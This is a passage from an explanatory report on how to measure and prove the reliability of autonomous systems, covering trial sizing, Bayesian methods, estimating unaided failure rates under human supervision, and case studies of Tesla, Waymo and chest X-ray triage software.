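**An update changes the system**, so, strictly, the count applies only to the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse that fault could be. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. A developer who updates an app every two weeks and adds up clean readings across versions therefore assumes that no update made the app worse.

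**The mix of conditions shifts.** Suppose an app misreads one label in 100,000 in good light and one in 2,000 in dim light. In a June trial, 5% of readings are in dim light, and the overall error rate is about one in 29,000. By December, 30% are in dim light, and the rate rises to about one in 6,400, so the app no longer meets a bar of one in 10,000.

**The worst conditions may never come up in a trial.** A condition that affects one trip in 50,000 has a 55% chance of being absent from a trial of 30,000 trips, so the trial could easily show no sign of the problem even if the car fails every time it meets that condition. Citywide blackouts, like the one in San Francisco, are rarer still. Evaluators have to stage such conditions rather than wait for them.

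### Why testing can't reach the strictest bars

Even if all these assumptions held, the strictest bars would be out of reach. Littlewood and Strigini considered software that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no other information, they derived the chance that it runs for a further time t:

chance of no failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, roughly what aviation requires, the observer would first have to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

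Testing many copies at once would still take too long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli from the same year, works this out for a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running together, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

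Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around the problem either, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones take ever longer to find. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to another program's faults and extended it to the aviation target. By that trend, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take 340,000 years to appear.

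According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but recognises that showing very high reliability this way is very difficult.

The argument holds for bars near one in a billion, but a bar of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials, which many developers can run. Testing time also depends on the kind of system. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input an hour and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, their 1.1 million years of testing would shrink to 32. They thought this had little relevance to flight computers, which process inputs many times a second. But a photo app may receive two requests a day from each user, and a computer can run through a year of one user's requests in minutes. The difficulty is then finding enough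 realistic photos and checking the answers. A robotaxi can't be tested this quickly outside a simulator, because each of its actions changes what its cameras record next.

### Adding what is known before the trial

Littlewood and Strigini's observer started with no information. A developer usually knows something about the system's design and earlier tests, and a Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the trial. The calculation then updates the prior with the trial's results. When a trial has few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate.

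Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed for cars, the assessor states a target failure rate, ε, and a confidence, θ, that the car already meets it. The assessor also states a floor, a rate so low that no car could beat it. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least support to the claim. If nobody dies in the trial, that prior puts all of θ exactly at the target and the rest just above the bar, p. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car meets the bar is

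θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set the bar at the human death rate and the target at a hundredth of that rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident in the target needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million, 73% more than RAND's. By the same formula, an assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million, and one who starts at 95% needs none, because that assessor already has the confidence the trial was meant to provide.

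The saving therefore depends on how well the developer can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is plausible for faults the backup can detect, but it wouldn't help with a pedestrian whom neither system recognises. A developer could also cite past projects. Littlewood and Strigini show that after n successes in n similar projects, someone who began with no information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% would take eight earlier cars, all known to kill fewer than one person in nine billion miles, and no developer has that record.

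The method also becomes very demanding after a death. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares how many billions of miles are needed under four methods.

| Method | 43 deaths; claimed rate 0.872 per 100 million miles | 1 death; claimed rate 0.412 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's test | 4.97 | 0.243 |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 6.40 | 1.15 |
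| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior (a standard neutral choice) | 6.33 | 0.948 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 78.9 | 3.88 |

RAND's method, in the first row, tests only whether the car beats the human rate of 1.09, while the other methods test whether it beats the stricter rate at the top of each column.

For the original claim, that the car is no worse than human drivers, the conservative formula requires about 1.6 billion miles after a single death, up from 69 million with no deaths. The rule of three, adjusted for one failure, requires 435 million. The conservative requirement rises so steeply because the assessor has said only that the rate is probably below the target. The rate could be as low as the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10^15 miles. At that rate a death would be almost impossible, so one counts as overwhelming evidence against the assessor's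 belief. The conservative approach is therefore worth using only for a car that has strong evidence behind it and has not yet killed anyone.

Zhao and colleagues (2020) also calculated how much of the old evidence still counts after an update. Suppose the previous version drove 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million more, and at 80% it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the assessor's 90% confidence applied to the old version, and only the weaker "no worse" belief carries over to the new one.

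The same reasoning applies when conditions change but the software doesn't. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The bar is one failure in 1,000 driving scenarios. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the confidence that the car meets the bar is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds almost nothing. These are numerical examples with assumed priors, so they don't show whether such claims hold up in a real fleet.

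The quality of the records limits every version of the calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only four failures of unknown type, the number of missed dangers could be anything from zero to four, and the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate could be anything from one in 16,700 to one in 5,500. Salako and Muhammad found that even attempts to use such coarse records cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

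### Simulation and oversampling

An evaluator can test rare dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards, as with the extra medicine labels in a sample of requests. Suppose heavy spray affects 1% of trips, and the limit for failures in spray is one per 100,000 trips overall. The car can then fail on at most one spray trip in 1,000, which takes 3,000 spray trips without a failure to show. It would take 300,000 trips of ordinary driving to include that many spray trips.

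The correction depends on knowing how common spray is. If it affects 3% of trips instead of 1%, the same test supports only a claim of one failure in about 33,000 trips. The staged spray also has to be as difficult and varied as real spray.

By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. The simulated miles are evidence about real roads only to the extent that the car fails in the simulator whenever it would fail on the road. An evaluator can check this by recreating real trips in the simulator. If 300 recreated trips include none where the car failed on the road but not in the simulator, then by the rule of three, such mismatches could still occur on up to one trip in 100. Billions of failure-free simulated miles can't lower that limit, and 300 real trips without a failure would have supported the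 same limit on the car's failure rate without a simulator.

To do better, the evaluator needs a reason to trust the simulator beyond a count of matching trips. Braking distance on a wet road follows well-understood physics, and engineers can compare simulated and real distances to the centimetre over a few hundred stops. A simulator validated this way can support claims about late braking. It is much harder to validate its predictions of whether a camera will recognise a person carrying a mattress. Salako and Muhammad cite an argument that tests based on selected scenarios still need a firmer statistical basis, including for claims about the simulation's fidelity. Simulation works well for finding failures and testing the response to known dangers, but it is weak evidence that the overall failure rate is very low.

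### Near misses and lesser harms

Another way to get more data is to count events that are more common than the harm itself, such as hard braking, close passes or minor injuries. This works only if the ratio between these events and the harm is known and stays the same.

A robotaxi can injure fewer people than human drivers do and still kill more. By RAND's figures, American drivers caused about 71 reported injuries for every death in 2013. Suppose a robotaxi halves the injury rate, to 38.5 per 100 million miles. If the ratio of injuries to deaths stayed the same, the death rate would halve too. But suppose the robotaxi avoids most low-speed collisions and occasionally fails to see an obstacle at full speed, so that there is one death for every 20 injuries. Its death rate is then 1.9 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09.

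Near misses can mislead in the same way. A car that keeps a generous distance from everything it sees will have few close passes, but it may have no near miss before it hits a pedestrian it never detects. Zhao and colleagues (2019) warn similarly about disengagements, when a human driver takes control from the car. Disengagements may fall because the software has improved, or because the driver has come to trust it and reacts less.

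Establishing the ratio of near misses to serious harms requires counting both in the same system, with enough serious harms to count. A developer can borrow the ratio from human drivers or an earlier version, but then has to explain why the new system's failures should follow the same pattern. Without that explanation, a fall in near misses is not a good reason to relax the bar, though a rise is still a good reason to stop a trial.

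### Sizing a trial

The evaluator should settle the following points before the first trial.

1. Write down the reliability bar, and fix the version of the system, including its settings.
2. Estimate the system's real failure rate from a pilot. Use it to choose how many failures to allow, so that a system as good as the pilot suggests has a reasonable chance of passing.
3. Multiply the number of trials by the design effect. If the total is too large, recruit more users or places before adding trials for each.
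4. List the conditions that could be dangerous but may not occur by chance. Give each one its own bar and its own staged trials.
5. Decide which changes to the software or the operating domain will restart the count. If some old evidence is to carry over, state how much and why.
6. Check that enough qualified people are available to grade the results, and record the type of every failure.
7. If the trial is still unaffordable, claim less. For example, 5,000 clean independent trials support a claim of one failure in about 1,700, and the evaluator can look for a narrower use in which that is good enough.

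The table gives the number of independent trials needed for 95% confidence.

| Bar | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 730,000 (the medicine app) | 2.2 million | 3.5 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 92 million miles (human death rate) | 275 million | 435 million | 578 million |
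| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

The medicine app's 100,000 users make 200,000 readings a day, so they would supply 2.2 million in 11 days, which would be enough if every reading were independent. But many users read the same few boxes every day. With a within-user correlation of 0.01, the trial needs about 2.8 million readings, or two weeks. At 0.05, the users could never supply enough, because each user's readings count as at most 20 independent ones, or 2 million in total. Checking 2.8 million answers at 30 seconds each would take about 23,000 hours. If users also scanned each box's barcode, software could look up the correct strength, and pharmacists would need to check only the readings that didn't match.

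## Measure the system while people still step in, then withdraw them

The trial sizes above assume that nobody steps in. A developer can rarely start that way with a robotaxi or an agent that pays invoices, because the first serious error could injure someone or empty an account. So a safety driver or a clerk stays in place, and the recorded harms reflect how the system and that person perform together. To find the system's failure rate on its own, the evaluator has to estimate how many failures the person prevented.

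### Four ways to estimate the unaided failure rate

Counting interventions is the easiest method, but it both overcounts and undercounts failures. Drivers sometimes take over when the car would have coped, and the count leaves out every failure they didn't notice. The count also depends on what the company tells its drivers, because the same car will have fewer interventions if they are told to wait a second longer before taking over.

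Engineers can identify unnecessary interventions by replaying each one in simulation. They load the sensor log from just before the takeover, delete the driver's input, and let the car's software continue to see whether it would have hit anything. The result is less reliable once the simulated car departs from the logged path, because a model then has to predict what other people in the scene, such as cyclists, would have done. If simulated cyclists are better at dodging than real ones, the car will look safer than it is. For a computer-use agent, an engineer can restore a copy of the accounts as they stood before the clerk stepped in and let the agent finish. In both cases, replay covers only the moments when somebody intervened.

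In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases while people do the job as usual, and nobody uses or corrects its outputs, so all its errors stay in the log. This works well for a program that reads X-rays, because its reading doesn't change the image, but less well for a system that acts. Driving software that runs silently while a person drives never has to recover from its own bad steering, and an agent that proposes clicks receives the screens that a clerk's clicks produced. The trial can therefore test single decisions, but not how errors build on each other.

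Blind second review finds errors that the first person let through, except those the reviewer also misses. The reviewer judges a random sample of approved cases without seeing the system's answer or the first person's decision. Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices and the clerk corrects 190 of them. A reviewer checks 1,000 of the other 9,810 and finds one wrong, which suggests that about ten got through. On that estimate, the agent's error rate is 2% and the clerk caught 95% of its errors. But with only one error found, the number that got through could plausibly be anything from one to about 55. The agent's error rate on these invoices would still be between 1.9% and 2.4%, but the clerk may have caught as few as 78% of the errors.

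### A thousand hours with 40 interventions

Suppose a robotaxi drives for 1,000 hours with a safety driver, who takes over 40 times, and nobody gets hurt. Replaying the takeovers shows that five of them prevented harm. The car's unaided failure rate is therefore about five per 1,000 hours, but with so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7.

Applied to the harm record alone, the rule of three turns 1,000 hours without harm into an upper limit of three harms per 1,000 hours. That limit is correct for the car and driver together, but the best estimate for the car alone, from replay, is five per 1,000 hours. Counting every takeover as a failure would give 40, eight times the replay estimate.

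Replay can also be wrong. Suppose it flags 80% of the takeovers that prevented harm and 5% of the others. If four of the 40 takeovers prevented harm, replay would flag five on average (3.2 correctly and 1.8 wrongly), so the best estimate falls to four. If replay instead flags only half of the takeovers that prevented harm and none of the others, the estimate is ten. And if it wrongly flags one in eight unnecessary takeovers, it would produce five flags on average even if the car had needed none of the 40. The evaluator can measure these error rates by replaying real crashes and near misses in which nobody intervened, since their outcomes are known.

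False flags matter more as the car improves. A cautious driver may keep taking over 40 times per 1,000 hours however good the car becomes. If 5% of harmless takeovers are flagged, the estimate can't fall below two per 1,000 hours.

The driver may also have missed dangerous failures. If a second reviewer watches recordings of 100 randomly chosen hours and finds one case where the car ran a red light at an empty junction without a takeover, that suggests ten such failures per 1,000 hours. This estimate is rough, but it is twice the rate found through replay.

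### A silent trial of 63,083 chest X-rays

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial program, Annalise CXR Enterprise, silently for 12 months at five National Health Service hospital sites in Britain. The program sorted 63,083 adult X-rays into normal and abnormal. The researchers compared its results with labels that separate software had produced from the radiologists' reports, and they found and excluded 412 cases that the labelling software had got wrong. Experts then reviewed cases where the program's result differed from the report, and identified 31 clinically significant findings that the program had missed.

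According to the published figures, 18.5% of the images could wait longer for a radiologist, and the program's rate of significant misses was 0.05%. Both percentages are out of all 63,083 images.

| What it counts | Number | Share of all images | Share of images the program called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program called the image normal | 12,422 | 19.7% | 100% |
| The program and the radiologist both called it normal | about 11,670 | 18.5% | 94% |
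| Clinically significant misses | 31 | 0.05% | 0.25% |

In use, a hospital would act on the program's verdict before it had the radiologist's, so it would set aside 19.7% of images. The denominator of the 0.05% figure also includes 50,661 images that the program called abnormal and so could not have wrongly cleared. For a patient whose image the program has cleared, the miss rate is 31 in 12,422, or about one in 400, with a plausible range from one in 590 to one in 280.

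Whether one in 400 is acceptable depends on what happens to the cleared images. Storey and colleagues propose moving them down the queue, where a radiologist would still read them, so a miss would cause a delay. If no radiologist read them, as with ChestLink's autonomous reports, the five sites would have sent out a wrong all-clear with clinical consequences about every 12 days.

The true number of misses is probably higher than 31, because experts reviewed only disagreements and so never saw findings that both the program and the radiologist missed. In the Danish study of 1,961 patients mentioned earlier, the radiologists' reports caught 87.2% of the abnormal images (Gotkine, 2024, *AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude Pathology in Chest Radiographs*). In Storey and colleagues' failure analysis, most of the program's misses were subtle lesions or lesions that overlapped with other structures,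 which are hard for people to spot too. If one in 400 of the images that both called normal hid a significant finding, there would be another 29 misses, almost doubling the total.

A second review could settle this. If specialists read 3,000 of the 11,670 without seeing either verdict and found nothing significant, then at most about one in 1,000 could have a significant finding, which would add no more than 12 to the 31.

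### What seven vehicle companies withheld

Robotaxi companies have the logs needed for such estimates, but outsiders don't. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, per mile or per trip, and how often that help changes what the vehicle does. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven declined to answer.

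Their reasons differed. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says only that the frequency varies and that Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, is confident in its procedures. May Mobility argued that the rate changes too fast for past figures to be informative, and that companies measure it so differently that comparisons could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and trade secrets. Zoox explained how its remote staff work but gave no rate. Tesla skipped the question, though it answered the ones before and after it, and referred to trade secrets at the end of its response.

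Waymo, which gave the fullest argument, replied that requests per mile have fallen materially and that competitors could learn about its engineering from the figures. It also called the raw number "not material" to judging the car, saying that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

The objections to the raw request rate are partly right, and they are a reason to publish more detail. A car that requests confirmation whenever it is slightly unsure will have a high rate and may be safer for it, and a company could lower its rate quickly by programming its cars to send fewer requests. Alongside the rate, a company could report how many requests its staff answered before the car resolved them, how many of those answers changed the car's plan, and how many of the original plans would have ended in harm when replayed. The last count, divided by miles driven, is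 part of the unaided failure rate.

Motional disclosed that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. These are shares of all interactions, so they can't show whether the car needs less help. The percentages would be the same if obstacle interactions fell from 90 to 60 while total interactions rose from 100 to 1,000.

Without the rate of remote help, nobody outside a company can tell how much of its safety record is due to the cars themselves. Waymo's staffing gives only an upper limit. If 70 assistants worked without pause and spent 30 seconds on each answer, they could give 1.4 million answers a week, or about one for every three miles that the fleet drives. The true rate could be anywhere from that to almost zero. Outsiders also can't predict what would happen if the company cut its remote staff, lost its connection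 or doubled its fleet. A crash record is still good evidence about the service as the company runs it now, helpers included, which is what a passenger needs to know. But it is weak evidence that the cars would do as well alone.

### Home robots with remote operators

With home robots, a hidden human operator may do whole tasks. The robot maker 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000 or $500 a month. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, praised NEO's hardware and how well a remote operator can control it. But he saw a major gap between what NEO could do and the autonomous robot 1X had promised customers for 2026, and he had yet to see any humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish. He advised 1X to sell NEO openly as a body for remote workers, with privacy safeguards, and develop autonomy from there.

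*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews evidence of what robots can do without human control. It places each task on a five-step scale: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production. In February 2026, none of its six household tasks had reached pilot deployment.

| Task | Stage | Evidence |
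|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | All parts shown, some in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Parts shown by different robots, never the whole job |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | No robot had taken the bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
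| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Water on leaves and floor; NEO's demonstration did not appear to be autonomous |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Single steps, with ingredients that people had prepared |

The evidence behind such tables comes in three kinds, which buyers often confuse. A demonstration, such as NEO watering a plant, shows at most that the machine can make the movements. If a person is controlling the machine, the demonstration is evidence about the hardware and the operator.

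Assisted success counts all finished jobs, whether the system or a person finished them. The record Loki Robotics describes in Rivière and Denain is, in effect, this kind of figure. The company claims more than six months of eight-hour cleaning shifts on campuses and in offices, but notes that many unusual cases needed a remote operator.

Unaided success counts only what the robot did alone. The best example in the assessment is a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions. This measures autonomy, but only for one simple, uniform item over one day. By the rule of three, 24 hours without an intervention is compatible with needing one every eight hours on average.

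A company can overstate how well its system works alone by counting only the tasks it attempted without help. Suppose a home robot receives 20 chores in a week. It attempts 14 on its own and completes 13. A remote operator steers it through the other six. The customer gets 19 finished chores, or 95%. The company might advertise an autonomous success rate of 13 in 14, or 93%. But the robot completed only 13 of the 20 without help, or 65%. If the operator took the six hardest chores, the robot would probably have failed most of them alone. The company can find out by letting the robot attempt such chores in a test kitchen, where a dropped pan does no damage.

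Remote operation also produces training data, so these figures can change quickly. *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an interview in Scientific American, describes how someone steers a robot through a task hundreds of times and engineers then train a model on the recordings. The interviewee, who devised a set of hard manipulation tasks, admits he wildly underestimated what robots could do with cameras alone. Yet Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites Stanford's latest AI Index for the finding that robots still fail about 88% of household tasks. A buyer should ask what share of chores operators take over, by type of chore and by month, because a fall in that share is the evidence that training is working.

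### Withdraw people in stages

A developer who knows roughly how often the system fails alone can start to remove the people, beginning with a silent trial.

| Stage | What people do | Evidence needed to move on | Signal for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Do the whole job | Errors are rare and visible enough for a supervisor to catch | None, since new versions start here |
| Supervised on the spot | Watch, and take over at once | Failures too fast for remote staff already meet the bar unaided | More harmful failures than the silent trial predicted |
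| Supervised remotely | Watch from a distance | Harmful failures with no request for help beforehand meet the bar | Lost connections, or failures that staff noticed too late |
| Help on request | Answer when the system asks | With requests left unanswered, the system still stops safely and meets the bar | Harm without a request, or a growing queue |
| None | Nothing during use | Continued checks on the record | Harm above the bar, or a kind of failure that nobody had tested for |

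For self-driving cars, most of the evidence of reliability has to be gathered before the driver leaves the seat. A collision usually develops in a second or two, too fast for remote staff to prevent, so the car has no human fallback for those failures once the driver leaves. An AI agent that queues its payments until evening can move to remote supervision much earlier, because the supervisor has hours to react.

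Small sites can't supply this evidence alone. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a supervised programme at one Singapore clinic that takes 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month. AI sorts the images, doctors can override the order in which radiologists see them, and radiologists still report on every one. If the AI cleared a fifth of the images and missed something significant in one cleared image in 400, as in the British trial, a miss would occur only every four to seven months. The clinic would need years to notice that the rate had doubled.

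Developers also tend to remove people first where the work is easiest, which makes the unaided record look better than it will be later. Choosing the unsupervised cars or days at random avoids this. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a randomised trial of AI in live use at five NHS trusts. The trusts took 93,326 X-rays, about half of them in sessions in which AI chose images for immediate review. Once a robotaxi company had enough evidence to remove the safety driver, the same design would let it compare otherwise similar days with and without one.

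Before withdrawing people, the developer should decide which signals would bring them back, while nobody yet has a launch to defend. Statistical signals are slow to detect serious harm. Suppose the bar is one serious injury in 10,000 hours and the fleet drives 8,000 hours a month. A fleet exactly at the bar would have two or more injuries in 19% of months and three or more in 5%, so a rule based only on statistics would wait for the third injury in a month. It is better to bring people back after the first injury, find the cause, and use milder failures as the statistical signal.

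Going back can also mean narrowing the operating domain. In November 2026, California's vehicle regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" after several cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its US markets, as Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports, but kept its cars running on other streets.

### Tesla's safety monitors

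Tesla's robotaxi service has gone through several of these stages in public. It opened in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. Tesla nevertheless told Markey in March 2026 that the service had been "fully autonomous" since it opened.

Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) gives Tesla's account of withdrawing its human monitors. In late July 2026, the company disclosed that its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor and with no "notable" incidents. It then removed monitors from most of its cars outside the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's permit rules still require them, and on 3 September it announced a million unmonitored miles. Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) had reported on 20 August that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. By 11 November,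 Tesla's Model Y taxis in Dallas were driving day and night with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

The July figures can't justify removing the monitors. By the rule of three, 380,000 miles without an incident support a claim of no more than one incident per 127,000 miles or so. RAND's figures imply that it would take 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that the cars are no worse than American drivers. The cars drove about 620,000 of the million miles in the six weeks after the July disclosure, so Tesla collected most of the evidence while it was already removing the monitors.

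Tesla may have had better evidence. Its monitors had ridden in the cars for a year, and replaying every intervention could have given a sound estimate of the unaided failure rate. But the July and September announcements reported miles rather than interventions, so outsiders can't check any decision based on the intervention data.

According to Tesla's letter to Markey, remote staff in Austin and Palo Alto replaced the monitors. They work through a queue of requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns them to it. As a last resort, they can drive the car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. By this account, the cars went straight from on-the-spot supervision to help on request, with no stage in which someone watched each car remotely.

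This remote driving has itself caused crashes. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026), citing an analysis by the news site Electrek, lists five collisions after a remote operator took control. In July 2025, the monitor in an Austin car couldn't get it to move, and the remote operator who took over drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In the other four collisions, the cars hit a construction barrier at 9 miles an hour, a tree stump, a parked car and a dumpster. All five belong in the harm rate as errors that people introduced. Tesla doesn't disclose how many times operators took control, so the collision rate per takeover is unknown. It would be one in ten if there were 50 takeovers and one in 1,000 if there were 5,000.

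Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous Tesla critic, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that these takeovers cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4, and that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than miles driven. Under Smith's standard for the cars in the San Francisco blackout, the first argument depends on whether these cars had stopped somewhere safe or in a traffic lane.

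The crash trend is hard to judge from outside Tesla. The company's incident reports rose 64%, from 22 in July to 36 in the September data, while its announced miles without a monitor rose 163% over roughly the same weeks. Dividing the reports by the miles doesn't give the incident rate with or without a monitor, because the 36 reports include rides with a monitor and the miles don't. The figures therefore don't settle the apparent contradiction with Motorhead, who used later data.

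Once the monitors are gone, some failures are discovered only if a bystander happens to film them. On 9 October, US regulators opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists the complaint and three social media videos as evidence and reports no crashes. The allegation may be wrong, but remote staff who only answer requests would be unlikely to learn of such speeding.

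Tesla's newest car, the Cybercab, also makes it harder to return to supervised testing. It has no steering wheel or pedals, and began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), an audit opened the same day, covers how Tesla certified that the car meets federal equipment standards, not how well it drives. If the Cybercab's failures exceed the bar, Tesla can't put a safety driver back in that car. It can restrict where and when the car drives or take it out of service, and repeat the supervised stage with test versions that have a steering wheel.

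Tesla already runs such versions in other states. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese report on US crash data published on 16 November, counts eight Cybercab crashes. Four involved driverless cars travelling at under 5 miles an hour in Austin and caused no injuries. The other four involved test cars with a supervising driver, one of which hit another vehicle at 53 miles an hour in Philadelphia. Tesla blacked out its descriptions of those four as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell whether the software failed, the driver failed to catch a software error, or another road user was to blame.

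## Read the record after the human is gone

Outsiders can learn little from Tesla's crash reports because the company redacts the details. Waymo publishes more, and its driverless taxis have the largest public record of any multimodal system working without a human operator present. Remote assistants still help the cars, at a rate Waymo doesn't disclose, so the crash record measures the cars and the assistants together.

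### Fifty million miles and 64 crashes

The most careful outside analysis of this record comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways, which the driverless cars didn't yet use. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million.

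At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes. They had 64, which is compatible with a long-run average of 49 to 82 over that distance, so Waymo's true rate is plausibly between 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles. Even the upper end is 60% below the human rate. Chance can't explain a gap that large, so any serious doubt has to be about how the researchers counted crashes or which drivers and roads they compared.

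Crash reports for automated cars and for human drivers are very different. An order from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes of automated cars. Until June 2025 it covered any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers usually have to report only injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and they fail to report more than half of all crashes.

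Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports from all the companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded cases on private property, cases in which a person was driving, and cases that weren't really crashes, leaving 736. For each of these, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, which together make 22%. To be cautious, they counted every "maybe" as reportable.

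That judgement determines the result. The table applies three definitions of a crash to Waymo's driverless cars, using the study's counts.

| What counts as a crash | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident left after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable, or maybe reportable | 64 | 1.3 | 68% lower |
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

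The first row is unfair to Waymo because it compares scrapes that the company had to report with crashes that people chose to report. But a critic could calculate it in good faith from public data. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 incidents they judged too minor, which is hard to believe.

Their own check suggests that their count of 159 may be too low, although they conclude that it is, if anything, too high. Police involvement appeared in the reports of 16% of the incidents they had judged unreportable, 42% of the maybes and 68% of the clear cases. Since they dismissed 577 incidents, 16% is about 92, and adding the other two groups gives roughly 180 incidents with police involvement. Some of these may be scrapes that interested police because the car had no driver. Raising Waymo's count by the same proportion would put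 its rate at about 1.45 per million, still far below 4.06.

The mileage comes from Waymo itself, because no federal rule requires companies to report it. Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, had 41 possibly reportable driverless crashes, but outsiders can't tell whether that was high or low for the distance driven. The same is true of the ten crashes that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had across all kinds of operation.

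### City by city

The overall figure combines cities with very different results. The intervals below are calculated from the number of crashes and assume that crashes are independent.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Crashes | Waymo's rate per million | Plausible range | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
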